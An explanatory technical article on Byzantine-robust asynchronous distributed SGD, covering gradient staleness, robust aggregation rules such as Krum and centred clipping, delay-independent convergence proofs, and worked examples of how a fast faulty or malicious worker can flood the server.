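# Byzantine-tolerant distributed optimisation with asynchronous workers

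## What are asynchronous workers and Byzantine workers?

Byzantine-tolerant distributed optimisation is the study of how to train a model on many machines when some may send wrong results. In the asynchronous case, the machines do not wait for one another. The subject combines two older lines of research. The theory of asynchronous computation dates from the 1970s and deals with the harm caused by late results. The theory of Byzantine faults takes its name from 1982 work by Lamport and colleagues on computers that must agree even though some of them may behave arbitrarily. In 2018, Damaskinos and colleagues published Kardam, the first training algorithm to handle both late and Byzantine machines.

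### The server, the workers and the delay of a gradient

The setting has one server and n workers. The server holds the model, a list x of d numbers. Training means lowering a loss f(x), the average error of the model over the data. A worker draws a random sample of data, computes the gradient g of the loss on that sample (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and sends it to the server. The server then takes a small step the other way:

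x(t) = x(t−1) − η·g

Here t counts the server's steps and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step. Each gradient is noisy because it is computed from a sample, but on average it equals the true gradient.

A synchronous server sends the same model to all n workers, waits for all n gradients, averages them and takes one step. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest worker needs. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) analyses an asynchronous server that takes a step as soon as any one gradient arrives and sends the new model back to that worker alone. The other workers carry on with the models they already have. The formula for the step stays the same, but g is now a gradient of the loss at x(t−τ), the model from τ steps earlier. The number τ is the delay, or staleness, of the gradient. A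 gradient of the newest model has τ = 1 here, but some papers count from 0, so their delays are smaller by one.

Suppose worker A takes 3 seconds to compute a gradient, worker B takes 7 and worker C takes 16. Messages take no time, and all three workers start on x(0).

| Seconds | Step t | Worker | Model it used | Delay τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | A | x(0) | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | A | x(1) | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | B | x(0) | 3 |
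| 9 | 4 | A | x(2) | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | A | x(4) | 1 |
| 14 | 6 | B | x(3) | 3 |
| 15 | 7 | A | x(5) | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | C | x(0) | 8 |

A synchronous server would have taken one step in these 16 seconds. The asynchronous server took eight, but some of the gradients it used were old.

Delay is measured in steps rather than seconds, so it also depends on how fast the other workers are. If A needed 1.5 seconds per gradient instead of 3, C's gradient would arrive at the same time, but its delay would be 13. Mishchenko and colleagues give an extreme example in which one worker needs a microsecond per gradient and another needs a second, so the slower worker has a delay of a million.

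The average delay cannot exceed the number of workers, n, however large the largest delay is. In the table, the average is 21/8, or about 2.6. Each worker's delays add up to the number of the last step it contributed to (for A, 1+1+2+1+2 = 7), so over T steps the delays of all n workers add up to at most nT. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) bases its analysis of late gradients on a relation of this kind.

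### Workers that may send anything

An honest worker follows the protocol, though its gradients may be noisy and late, while a Byzantine worker may send anything at any time. Byzantine behaviour can be accidental or malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels among the causes, and *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) adds software bugs and poisoned datasets. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) also counts a worker as Byzantine if its correct gradient is damaged on the way to the server, since the server cannot distinguish this from a worker sending a bad gradient.

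Proofs have to cover the worst behaviour the definition allows. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that Byzantine workers know the server's algorithm, see the honest gradients before choosing their own and can act together. Real faults are usually milder, but a worst-case guarantee covers them too, so nobody has to predict which faults will occur.

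The server does not know which workers are Byzantine. At most it knows an upper bound f on their number, or equivalently an upper bound δ = f/n on their share. Several of the rules below need such a bound as input. The server is assumed to be honest. It is a single point of failure, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that standard replication techniques can remove this weakness.

### Robust aggregators

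A synchronous server combines n gradients of the same model into one. If it simply averages them, a single Byzantine worker can control the result. Suppose five workers each report a value for one coordinate. The four honest workers report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which have a mean of 1.1. An attacker who controls the fifth worker and wants the server to use −5 sends −29.4. The mean of all five values is then exactly −5, and the model moves more than four times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector.

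The median of the same five numbers is 1.0. Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1. More generally, the median of n numbers lies between two honest values whenever n > 2f.

Several rules extend the idea to gradients, which are long vectors. The value in brackets is each rule's output for the five numbers above.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately (1.0).
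- The trimmed mean sorts each coordinate, drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 (0.97).
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n vectors. With single numbers it coincides with the ordinary median (1.0).
- Krum gives every vector a score, the sum of squared distances to its n−f−2 nearest neighbours, and returns the vector with the lowest score. Its guarantee needs n > 2f+2 (1.0, with f = 1).
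- Centred clipping starts from an anchor a, usually the previous round's result. It shortens each difference g−a to a length of at most r and adds the average of the shortened differences to a. No worker can then shift the result away from the anchor by more than r/n (0.98, with a = 1.0 and r = 0.5).

Krum scores each vector using only its distances to near neighbours because two Byzantine workers could collude to defeat a score that counted distances to all the vectors. One would send a vector far away, which would shift the average of all the vectors towards it. The other would send that average, and Krum would select it.

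Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, gave the definition that much later work uses. Suppose that a share δ < 1/2 of the vectors may be arbitrary and that any two honest vectors satisfy E‖g_i − g_j‖² ≤ ρ², where E is the expected value and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. Let ḡ be the mean of the honest vectors. A rule is a robust aggregator, with constant c, if its output ĝ always satisfies

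E‖ĝ − ḡ‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²

So the error shrinks when there are fewer Byzantine workers or when the honest workers agree more closely. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that every rule has an error of at least order δρ² on some input, however many workers there are, and that the error can be arbitrarily large when δ exceeds 1/2.

When δ = 0, the right-hand side of the definition is zero, so the rule must return the exact mean, which the median does not do. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of honest values with density 3/x⁴ above 1. Their mean is 1.5 and their median is about 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* that the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum satisfy the definition once the server adds a mixing step before them. Centred clipping satisfies it without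 this step, given a good enough anchor, although the published proof covers only δ ≤ 0.1 and has c = 4000, with no attempt to tighten either number.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure robustness without probabilities. Their coefficient κ* is the largest possible ratio of an aggregation rule's squared error to the variance of the honest vectors, over all inputs and all choices of which workers are honest. With n workers, f of them Byzantine, no rule can get below f/(n−2f). For 101 workers, one of them Byzantine, that limit is about 0.01, while their lower bound for Krum is 1. Krum returns a single worker's vector, so it loses the benefit of averaging. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, and the paper also gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

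### Momentum against a small repeated bias

A robust aggregator limits the size of the error in one step but doesn't stop the error from pointing in the same direction every time. An attacker can exploit this by sending gradients that look honest but have a bias in one direction that is smaller than the ordinary noise. Over many steps, the honest workers' noise cancels out and the bias adds up.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that no algorithm can avoid the problem unless it tracks which worker sent what in earlier rounds. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum do not track this. For every such algorithm, there is a bowl-shaped loss function, with curvature of at least μ, on which the loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ however long training runs. Here σ² is the variance of an honest worker's gradient.

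Their remedy is momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients,

m ← (1−β)·g + β·m,

and sends m instead of g. With β close to 1, this averages over roughly the last 1/(1−β) gradients. Suppose the noise in one coordinate has standard deviation 1 and the attacker adds a bias of 0.3. In a single gradient the bias is invisible. In the average of 100 gradients the noise has shrunk to 0.1, and the same bias now stands three standard deviations out, so the attacker must either shrink it or expose it to the aggregator. With momentum and any robust aggregator, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient norm falls roughly as √((σ²/T)·(1/n + δ)), which goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. In their image-classification experiments with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all five of the rules listed above.

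The argument holds only if the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. If a different set could misbehave in each round, a worker's history would not indicate whether it is Byzantine in the current round, and the lower bound would apply to every algorithm.

An earlier paper, *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018), uses workers' past messages more drastically. The server averages everything a worker has sent since the start and permanently excludes any worker whose average strays too far. The proof covers only convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global minimum.

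### Assumptions and guarantees

Most of the theorems in this field share a handful of assumptions.

The loss is L-smooth, meaning that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x−y‖ for any two models x and y, where ∇f is the true gradient over all the data. This assumption makes late gradients usable, because if the model has moved a distance r since a worker received it, the true gradient has changed by at most L·r.

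An honest gradient g is unbiased, so its mean is ∇f(x), where x is the model the worker used. Its variance is at most σ², so E‖g − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ². Except in theorems that allow different data on different workers, all honest workers draw from the same distribution. Two independent honest gradients of the same model then satisfy the closeness condition with ρ² = 2σ², and the aggregator's error is of order cδσ².

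Some results also need a bound G on the length of gradients. Koloskova and colleagues bound only the true gradient, use the bound for only some of their results, and remark that it is often unrealistic because G may have to be very large. Otsuka and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every sampled gradient is bounded, which rules out even Gaussian noise but lets the server shorten any vector longer than G without changing any sent by an honest worker.

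The theorems give three kinds of guarantee. For losses with many valleys, such as those of neural networks, the usual result is a bound on the average squared gradient norm, (1/T)·Σ E‖∇f(x(t))‖². A small value means the models visited during training were, on average, close to stationary points, where the loss is locally flat. A stationary point need not be a good minimum, but finding the best minimum is intractable in general.

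For convex losses, a theorem can bound the excess loss, E[f(x(T)) − f(x*)], where x* is the best model. This bound is stronger because it compares the result with the optimum. Alistarh and colleagues reach an excess loss of ε after O(1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + δ²/ε²) steps, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that the last two terms are necessary. Adding workers reduces the middle term but does not change the δ² term. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) uses the same measure for asynchronous workers.

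Almost-sure convergence means that, with probability one, the sequence of models approaches the set of stationary points. It concerns individual training runs, whereas the other two concern averages over runs. It doesn't by itself give a convergence rate. It also requires shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as η = 1/t. Blanchard and colleagues proved almost-sure convergence for synchronous workers, under a condition on the shape of the loss far from the origin that excludes some common neural networks. Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped that condition but proved convergence only in expectation. For asynchronous workers, Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, prove almost-sure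 convergence and a separate rate. Their rate is for the gradient norm rather than its square, so the exponent of nearly −1/4 corresponds to the −1/2 that is common elsewhere.

Many bounds contain a part that does not shrink however long training runs. This part is the error floor. When every worker reports exactly once per round, the bound of Otsuka and colleagues on the squared gradient norm after R rounds is of order

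√(Lσ²Δ/(hR)) + LΔ/R + cδσ²,

where h is the number of honest workers and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The first two terms vanish as R grows and the third does not contain R. Once the squared gradient norm is down to about cδσ², the theorem no longer guarantees any progress. A floor in a bound can be an artefact of the proof, but this one is real for rules that look only at the current gradients. Momentum can remove it, and larger samples lower it by reducing σ².

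### One gradient at a time

Every rule in the list above takes n vectors and relies on the honest majority being close together, which they are because they all estimate the gradient of the same model. An asynchronous server receives one gradient at a time, and different workers may have computed theirs on different versions of the model. The server has to decide what to do with each gradient as it arrives, and taking the median of a single gradient just returns that gradient. Dahan and Levy describe the use of robust aggregators in this setting as "not straightforward", and Xie and colleagues write that there is "nothing to compare to or aggregate". Collecting the last few gradients does not guarantee an honest majority either, because a Byzantine worker that reports often enough (a flooding attack) may have sent all of them.

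The server could instead store each worker's latest gradient and aggregate these. Every worker then counts equally, but their gradients are computed at different models. After step 8 in the table, the latest gradients from A, B and C were computed at x(5), x(3) and x(0), respectively. If no step was longer than ηG, the models used by A and C can be up to 5ηG apart, and the true gradients at those models can differ by up to 5LηG, even without sampling noise. This increases the honest spread ρ, and with it the error c·δ·ρ² that the aggregator allows. A Byzantine worker can hide a larger bias among late honest gradients than among fresh ones, and it can make the honest gradients even later by reporting more often.

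## How much do late gradients cost when every worker is honest?

If every worker is honest, late gradients do almost no harm to asynchronous SGD in the long run. After enough steps, its guarantee is the same as if no gradient had been late. This result dates only from 2022, and in most earlier bounds the harm was proportional to the largest delay in the whole run. Robust methods are judged against the newer guarantee and should come close to it when no worker is Byzantine.

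### Bounds that depend on the largest delay

The older proofs bounded the error from each late gradient separately. If gradients have length at most G, a delay of τ causes an error of up to LτηG. To keep this error small for every gradient, the step size η had to be of order 1/(Lτmax), where τmax is the largest delay. A larger τmax therefore meant smaller steps and more of them. In the best of these bounds, bringing the squared gradient norm down to ε took on the order of σ²/ε² + τmax/ε steps, leaving out L and Δ.

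Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, showed that a slowdown proportional to the delay can happen if the step size stays fixed. Their example is the loss f(x) = x²/2, with gradient x and minimum at 0. With a step size of 0.1 and no noise, a fast worker takes 50 steps, each of which shrinks x by a tenth, and brings the model to 0.5% of its starting distance from the minimum. A slow worker then delivers a gradient it computed at the start, which moves the model by 10% of the starting distance, past the minimum and out to 9.5% on the other side. The fast worker alone would have come that close in about 22 steps. If it had taken 1,000 steps first, the late gradient would still have moved the model out to 10%. They also proved that, with suitably reduced steps, the slowdown for strongly convex losses is at most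 of order √(τmax·n).

In a cluster of similar machines, the largest delay is modest. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning*, measured an average delay close to 30 with 30 workers, and fewer than one gradient in 10,000 had a delay above 60. The older bounds are poor when there are stragglers, workers much slower than the rest, because a single long pause by one worker is enough to make τmax huge.

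### The virtual sequence

Mishchenko et al. and Koloskova et al. removed the dependence on the largest delay with a better proof. They compare the real models x(t) with a virtual sequence y(t), which applies each gradient when its computation starts. This sequence exists only in the proof, because the server does not have those gradients yet at that point.

All n workers start on x(0), so the virtual sequence begins by applying all n of those gradients:

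y(1) = x(0) − η·(sum of the n gradients started at x(0))

After step t, the worker that has just reported receives x(t) and starts a new gradient g(x(t)). The virtual sequence applies it at once:

y(t+1) = y(t) − η·g(x(t))

Both sequences apply the same gradients, but the real one applies them later. They can therefore differ only by gradients that have started and not yet arrived. Take workers A, B and C from the earlier table, just after step 5. The real model x(5) contains five gradients. The virtual model y(5) contains those five, plus the one B is computing at x(3) and the one C is computing at x(0). In general,

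x(t) − y(t) = η·(sum of the n−1 gradients in flight)

The number is n−1 because the worker that has just reported has nothing in flight. C's gradient adds one gradient to this sum whether it arrives 8 steps late or 8 million.

The convergence rate follows in three steps.

1. If gradients have length at most G, the two sequences are never more than (n−1)ηG apart.

2. The virtual sequence moves almost like ordinary SGD. Each new gradient is a fresh sample with mean ∇f(x(t)), though the sequence applies it at y(t). For η ≤ 1/(2L), smoothness gives

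   E f(y(t+1)) ≤ E f(y(t)) − (η/4)·E‖∇f(x(t))‖² + (L/2)·η²σ² + (η/2)·L²·E‖x(t) − y(t)‖²

   The second term on the right is progress, the third is sampling noise and the fourth is the price of lateness.

3. Over T steps the loss can fall by at most about Δ. Adding up the inequalities and dividing by ηT bounds the average squared gradient norm, up to constant factors, by

   Δ/(ηT) + Lησ² + (nLηG)²

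A large η makes the first term small and the other two large. With the best η, which must also stay below 1/(2nL), the bound of Mishchenko and colleagues is of order

√(LΔσ²/T) + (nLΔG/T)^(2/3) + nLΔ/T

The first term is the same as for SGD with T gradients and no delays. The other terms depend on the number of workers but not on the delays, and they shrink faster than the first as T grows.

Without a bound on gradient length, the gradients in flight could be very large. Both groups handle this by reducing the step size for late gradients to at most 1/(4Lτ), where τ is the gradient's delay. The middle term then disappears, leaving √(LΔσ²/T) + nLΔ/T. In the example with the loss x²/2, the late gradient has a delay of 51, so its step size falls from 0.1 to about 0.005, and it moves the model by 0.5% of the starting distance instead of 10%. Zhang and colleagues had already divided the step size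 by the delay in 2015, but their proof assumed that no delay exceeded 2n.

Koloskova and colleagues reduce the step only for delays above n, and their theorem also holds if the server drops those gradients instead. The average delay is at most n, so at most half of the gradients can have a delay above 2n. Dropping these at most doubles the number of gradients needed, and no remaining delay exceeds 2n.

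For step sizes that depend on the delay, the proof by Mishchenko and colleagues also requires the delays to be independent of the data samples. This assumption can fail when a model trains on texts of different lengths. Long texts take longer to process, so their gradients get smaller steps, and short texts influence the model more.

### Nine fast workers and one slow one

Suppose nine workers take one second per gradient and a tenth worker takes 100 seconds. In 100 seconds the fast workers deliver 900 gradients and the slow worker delivers one, so the server takes 901 steps. The slow worker's gradient has a delay of about 900. A fast worker's gradient usually has a delay of 9, and the average delay over all 901 gradients is just under 10.

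The table compares the noise-free part of each guarantee after S seconds, in units of LΔ. R is the number of synchronous rounds.

| Method | Noise-free term | After S seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous SGD | 1/R | 100/S |
| Asynchronous, older bounds | τmax/T | 100/S |
| Asynchronous, constant steps (Koloskova and colleagues) | √(n·τmax)/T | 10.5/S |
| Asynchronous, smaller steps for late gradients | n/T | 1.1/S |

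The older bounds did not guarantee any gain over waiting for the slowest worker, whereas the last row shows a 90-fold improvement. The noise term also improves, because the asynchronous server uses 90 times as many gradients in the same time.

These theorems cover plain SGD and leave out constant factors, so late gradients can slow training more in practice. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning*, measured the slowdown by adding random delays in simulated training. With the optimiser Adam, some networks needed up to six times as many batches of data to reach the same accuracy. Delays slowed deeper networks more than shallow ones. On a small image classifier with delays of up to 16, plain SGD needed less than twice as many batches, but momentum, Adam and RMSProp were much more sensitive to delay. Momentum's sensitivity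 is a problem for robust training, where momentum is the standard remedy for a small repeated bias.

### The shortest possible training time

In the example, the server would do slightly better without the slow worker. With only the nine fast workers, the noise-free term falls from 1.1/S to 1/S, and the server loses one gradient in 901. In general, adding a worker improves this term only if the worker's time per gradient is less than the harmonic mean of the other workers' times.

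Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, turned this observation into a method. The server discards any gradient whose delay reaches a threshold K and gives that worker the newest model. It applies all other gradients with the same step size. The time needed to bring the squared gradient norm down to ε is of order

min over m of H(m)·(LΔ/ε)·(1 + σ²/(mε))

where H(m) is the harmonic mean of the seconds per gradient of the m fastest workers. The server thus does as well as if it had known the best group of workers in advance. It needs no knowledge of their speeds, which may change during training. No method of this kind can be faster by more than a constant factor, because Tyurin and Richtárik had proved a matching lower bound in 2023. Until then, the only method known to reach that bound was partly synchronous. It collected a batch of gradients of the same model and threw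 away all the others.

A suitable threshold is K = σ²/ε, the value used in *Birch SGD* (2025), a framework that covers several asynchronous methods. With all delays below K, even the older bound gives σ²/ε² + K/ε steps, and at this threshold the two terms are equal. Delays this short therefore at most double the number of steps. The threshold also fits the example, where, by the formula above, including the slow worker helps only if σ²/ε exceeds 891. At roughly that value, K becomes large enough to accept the slow worker's gradients.

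The gain over the 2022 guarantees is only about 10% in this example, but it grows with the number of workers. Maranjyan and colleagues consider a case where the i-th worker needs √i seconds per gradient. If σ²/ε = 100, the 2022 guarantee is of order 100·LΔ/ε seconds with 10,000 workers and 1,000·LΔ/ε with a million, so extra workers make it worse. Ringmaster's guarantee is about 10·LΔ/ε in both cases. These figures assume that messages take no time. Otherwise, *Birch SGD* adds the time to send a gradient to the time to compute it, because Ringmaster sends each gradient separately.

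When workers hold different data, the server cannot simply ignore the slow ones, since the model would then be biased towards the data of the fast ones. Maranjyan and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringleader ASGD*, solved this case with a method that uses every gradient. The server keeps a table of gradients from all the workers and bases its steps on the whole table. The time needed is of order

(LΔ/ε)·(s_max + s_avg·σ²/(nε))

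where s_max and s_avg are the largest and the average number of seconds per gradient. In the example these are 100 and 10.9. A synchronous server has 100 in both places, so Ringleader cuts the noise part about ninefold. The first 100 remains because only the slow worker has its data. This time is also optimal, provided that a slightly stronger smoothness condition holds with a constant not much larger than the usual L. In experiments with 100 workers on two small image datasets, reported by Maranjyan (2025), in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, Ringleader was also faster than a synchronous method with the same theoretical guarantee.

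### Clipping instead of bounded gradients

The first version of the virtual-sequence proof assumed that every gradient has length at most G. A server can enforce such a limit by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than r to length r. The n−1 gradients in flight, multiplied by the step size η, then add up to less than nηr in length, whatever their delays. Koloskova and colleagues expected in 2022, without proof, that clipping would protect against stragglers, and *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (Erickson and Johansson, 2026) proved it.

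The difficulty is that clipping introduces a bias, since the average of clipped gradients generally differs from the true gradient. If the proof assumes only that the noise has bounded variance, an error remains however long training runs. Erickson and Johansson therefore assume that very large noise is rare. Their noise model, called sub-Weibull, requires

E exp((‖g − ∇f(x)‖/σ)^(1/θ)) ≤ 2

The number θ sets how heavy the tails are. Gaussian noise has θ = 1/2, exponential noise has θ = 1, and larger values allow more extreme gradients. The paper reports an estimate of θ = 2.71 from training an image classifier, for which the usual Gaussian assumption would have been far too optimistic.

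Under this model, clipped asynchronous SGD with a constant step size reaches a gradient norm of √ε in about

σ²/ε² + σn/ε^(3/2) + n/ε

steps, up to logarithmic factors and again leaving out L and Δ. The largest delay does not appear. Compared with the bound for gradients of length at most G, the noise level σ replaces G, which may be far larger. The server also no longer has to choose its step size according to a largest delay that it cannot know in advance.

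The paper also gives the first high-probability guarantee for asynchronous SGD. Earlier results bound the average over many runs, which is less useful for large models because few people train one many times. The number of steps needed to succeed with probability 1−p grows only by powers of log(1/p), with σ² multiplied by log(1/p)^(2θ). It grows faster when the noise has heavy tails. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% doubles the leading term for Gaussian noise but multiplies it by about 43 when θ = 2.71.

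In simulations with 16 workers, half of them four or eight times slower than the rest, clipping reached the target accuracy on an image task 1.8 times faster than plain asynchronous SGD and 1.5 times faster than Ringmaster. However, even when the slow workers were eight times slower, the largest delay was only about 72 steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about the extreme delays for which the theorem matters most.

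### Where the argument fails with Byzantine workers

Suppose the tenth worker in the example is Byzantine and sends 100 updates every second instead of one every 100 seconds. The nine honest workers still send one each per second, so 92% of all updates come from the Byzantine worker.

The first step of the proof still holds, because the real and virtual sequences differ by only n−1 updates and clipping limits the length of every update, including the Byzantine ones. The second step fails because it needs each update to have mean ∇f(x(t)), and a Byzantine update can point in any direction. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the virtual sequence may itself consist almost entirely of Byzantine updates, so staying close to it does not help. Their own proof adds a second virtual sequence without those updates. With clipping, the honest workers can move the model by at most 9ηr per second, while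 the Byzantine worker can move it by 100ηr per second.

The average delay is also still 10, but the honest gradients now have a delay of about 109 each and the Byzantine updates a delay of about 1. Rules that penalise lateness therefore penalise the honest workers. A server that reduces the step size for delays above n would shrink every honest gradient and apply the Byzantine updates in full. A Ringmaster server with a threshold of 50 would discard every honest gradient.

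## Why can one fast dishonest worker defeat the server?

If an asynchronous server uses every gradient it receives, a worker that reports ten times as often has ten times the influence. Byzantine workers can report more often than honest ones because they can send made-up vectors instead of spending time computing gradients. A Byzantine worker can therefore gain influence by flooding the server with these vectors. Flooding can also happen by accident, for example when a faulty worker resends the same gradient in a loop.

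### The impossibility theorem

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can prevent convergence unless something restricts it. They call a training method Byzantine-resilient if the true gradient at x(t) converges to zero almost surely, on every loss that meets their assumptions, despite up to f Byzantine workers. Their theorem is:

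A method cannot be Byzantine-resilient for any f ≥ 1 if it accepts an unlimited number of successive gradients from one worker and delays are unlimited.

The proof describes a run in which training fails. Nothing limits how slow the honest workers are, so a Byzantine worker may be faster than all of them. The server may then receive and accept gradients only from that worker, and the worker can steer the model in any direction.

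Suppose the true loss is x²/2, which is minimised at 0. At every model x it receives, the Byzantine worker sends x − 10. An honest worker would send the same gradient if the loss were (x−10)²/2, and a server without data cannot tell which loss is real. If the server accepts these gradients, the model approaches 10, where the true gradient is 10 instead of 0. If the server refuses them until other workers have reported, it has limited how many successive gradients it accepts from one worker.

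An occasional honest gradient is not enough to correct the model. If the Byzantine worker sends m gradients for each honest one, plain SGD settles where x + m(x−10) = 0, so x = 10m/(m+1). For m = 99, x = 9.9.

Damaskinos and colleagues also sketch a proof through consensus, the problem of getting several machines to agree on one value when some may be faulty. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may stop. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that a resilient SGD method without limits on successive gradients could be used to solve consensus, so no such method can exist.

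The paper does not give the construction, and it is not obvious how one would work. Consensus is hard partly because no machine can decide for the others, but here an honest server can. The 1985 theorem also concerns deterministic protocols that must reach an exact decision, while SGD is random and only has to approach a stationary point in the limit. The direct proof does not depend on the sketch.

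### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem is worded for any distributed SGD method, but its proof assumes that the server has no information except what the workers send. A year later, Xie and colleagues proved convergence for a method that sets no limit on worker delays, the number of successive gradients, or the number of Byzantine workers. The two results are compatible because their server tests each gradient on a trusted dataset. In the example above, such a server could detect that moving towards 10 raises the loss. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* includes the condition missing from the theorem's wording, stating that a server must limit how often it updates the model when it holds no data of its own.

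The proof also lets the Byzantine worker choose its own speed. Paul and colleagues assume instead that every worker is equally likely to send the next update. One worker can then send any number of updates in a row, but long runs are rare. With ten workers, the chance that a particular worker sends all the next five updates is 1 in 100,000. The method can handle unequal probabilities by giving less weight to workers that report more often, but the server must then know the probabilities, and a Byzantine worker can change its own probability at any time.

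Other methods restrict the flood more directly:

- Kardam, the method of Damaskinos and colleagues, limits how many of the most recently accepted gradients can come from any f workers.
- *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* makes the server wait for updates from several groups of workers before each step.
- Dahan and Levy assume that Byzantine workers have sent less than half of all updates at every point in training.
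- Otsuka and colleagues shrink the steps for repeated reports from the same worker.

A bound on the delay also limits flooding, because delay is counted in steps. If nine honest workers always have delays of at most 99, each reports at least once in any 99 steps, so at most 90 of those steps can be Byzantine. Otsuka and colleagues object that assumptions of this kind "circumvent the main challenge", since a Byzantine worker can make honest delays as large as it likes. The bound is also not a sufficient defence by itself, because it still allows a large majority of the steps to be Byzantine.

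### A worked example of flooding

The loss is still x²/2, whose gradient at x is x. Nine honest workers each send one gradient per second, while one Byzantine worker sends k updates per second, each with the value −1. The server subtracts η times each value it receives, so each Byzantine update raises x by η. With small steps and no sampling noise, the honest workers lower x by 9ηx per second and the Byzantine worker raises it by kη. The model settles where these are equal, at x = k/9.

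If the server doesn't limit gradient size, the attacker does not need to be fast, because it could send −100 instead of −1. The server can prevent this by clipping every gradient to a size of at most 1, but then the honest workers can pull the model down by at most 9η per second, however far it is from the minimum. The model still rests at k/9 while k is below 9, but once k exceeds 9, Byzantine updates outnumber honest ones and the model rises without limit at (k−9)η per second.

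| k | Byzantine share of updates | Honest delay (steps) | Resting point without clipping | Resting point with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 36% | 14 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 53% | 19 | 1.11 | none: rises by η per second |
| 90 | 91% | 99 | 10 | none: rises by 81η per second |

The Byzantine share of the workers is 10% in every row.

Flooding also makes the honest gradients staler, because the server takes k+9 steps in the second an honest worker needs to compute one. Raising k from 1 to 90 raises the honest delay from about 10 steps to about 99 (from 9 to 98 if a fresh gradient counts as delay 0), while the delay of the Byzantine updates falls from 10 steps to 1.1.

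Taking smaller steps for late gradients makes the damage worse. If the server divides each step by the gradient's delay, without clipping, the resting point moves from k/9 to k²/9. For k = 90, it moves from 10 to 900.

Otsuka and colleagues tested floods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The honest workers sent 16,000 updates in each test, and five Byzantine workers sent between 8,000 and 240,000 more, or 33% to 94% of the total. In one version of the attack, every Byzantine update was the same vector of length 10. In the other, each update had the same length but a new random direction. Repeating one vector should do far more damage to an undefended server, because 240,000 copies add up to a vector 240,000 times as long, while 240,000 random vectors typically add up to one only about 490 times as long.

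### Silence, delay and false version numbers

A Byzantine worker can also do harm by sending nothing. When delays have no limit, the server cannot tell whether a silent worker has stopped or is just slow. A server that applies gradients one at a time loses only that worker's contribution. According to the supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, Kardam keeps making progress if the Byzantine workers fall silent, because at least 2f+1 honest workers still update the model.

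A silent worker does more harm when the server waits for it. In the method of Otsuka and colleagues, a round ends only when every worker has reported, and each further report from the same worker within a round gets a smaller step. One silent worker therefore keeps the round open while the steps shrink towards zero. If each repeat shrinks the step by a factor of 1.5, a worker's tenth repeat has less than 2% of the full weight. The convergence theorem still holds but stops being useful, because it counts steps by their weight and the total weight stops growing.

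*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* uses a timer to handle workers that send nothing. The server sorts workers into groups and takes a step only when every group has delivered a gradient. If no step happens within a set time, the server discards the stored gradients and reassigns workers so that those that have responded are spread evenly across the groups. The experiments set this time to one second for images and five seconds for text. A shorter time discards more useful gradients, while a longer one lets silent workers delay training for longer.

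A worker can also compute a correct gradient and hold it back until applying it would do harm. In the example by Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, a slow worker's old gradient pushed the model past the minimum. A Byzantine worker can cause the same overshoot by delaying its gradient, and the server cannot distinguish this from an honest delay.

An attacker can also time a flood. If it can see which honest gradients are in transit, it can send a burst of updates to increase the delay of a particularly useful one. This violates the assumption, which Dahan and Levy also make, that delays are independent of the data samples.

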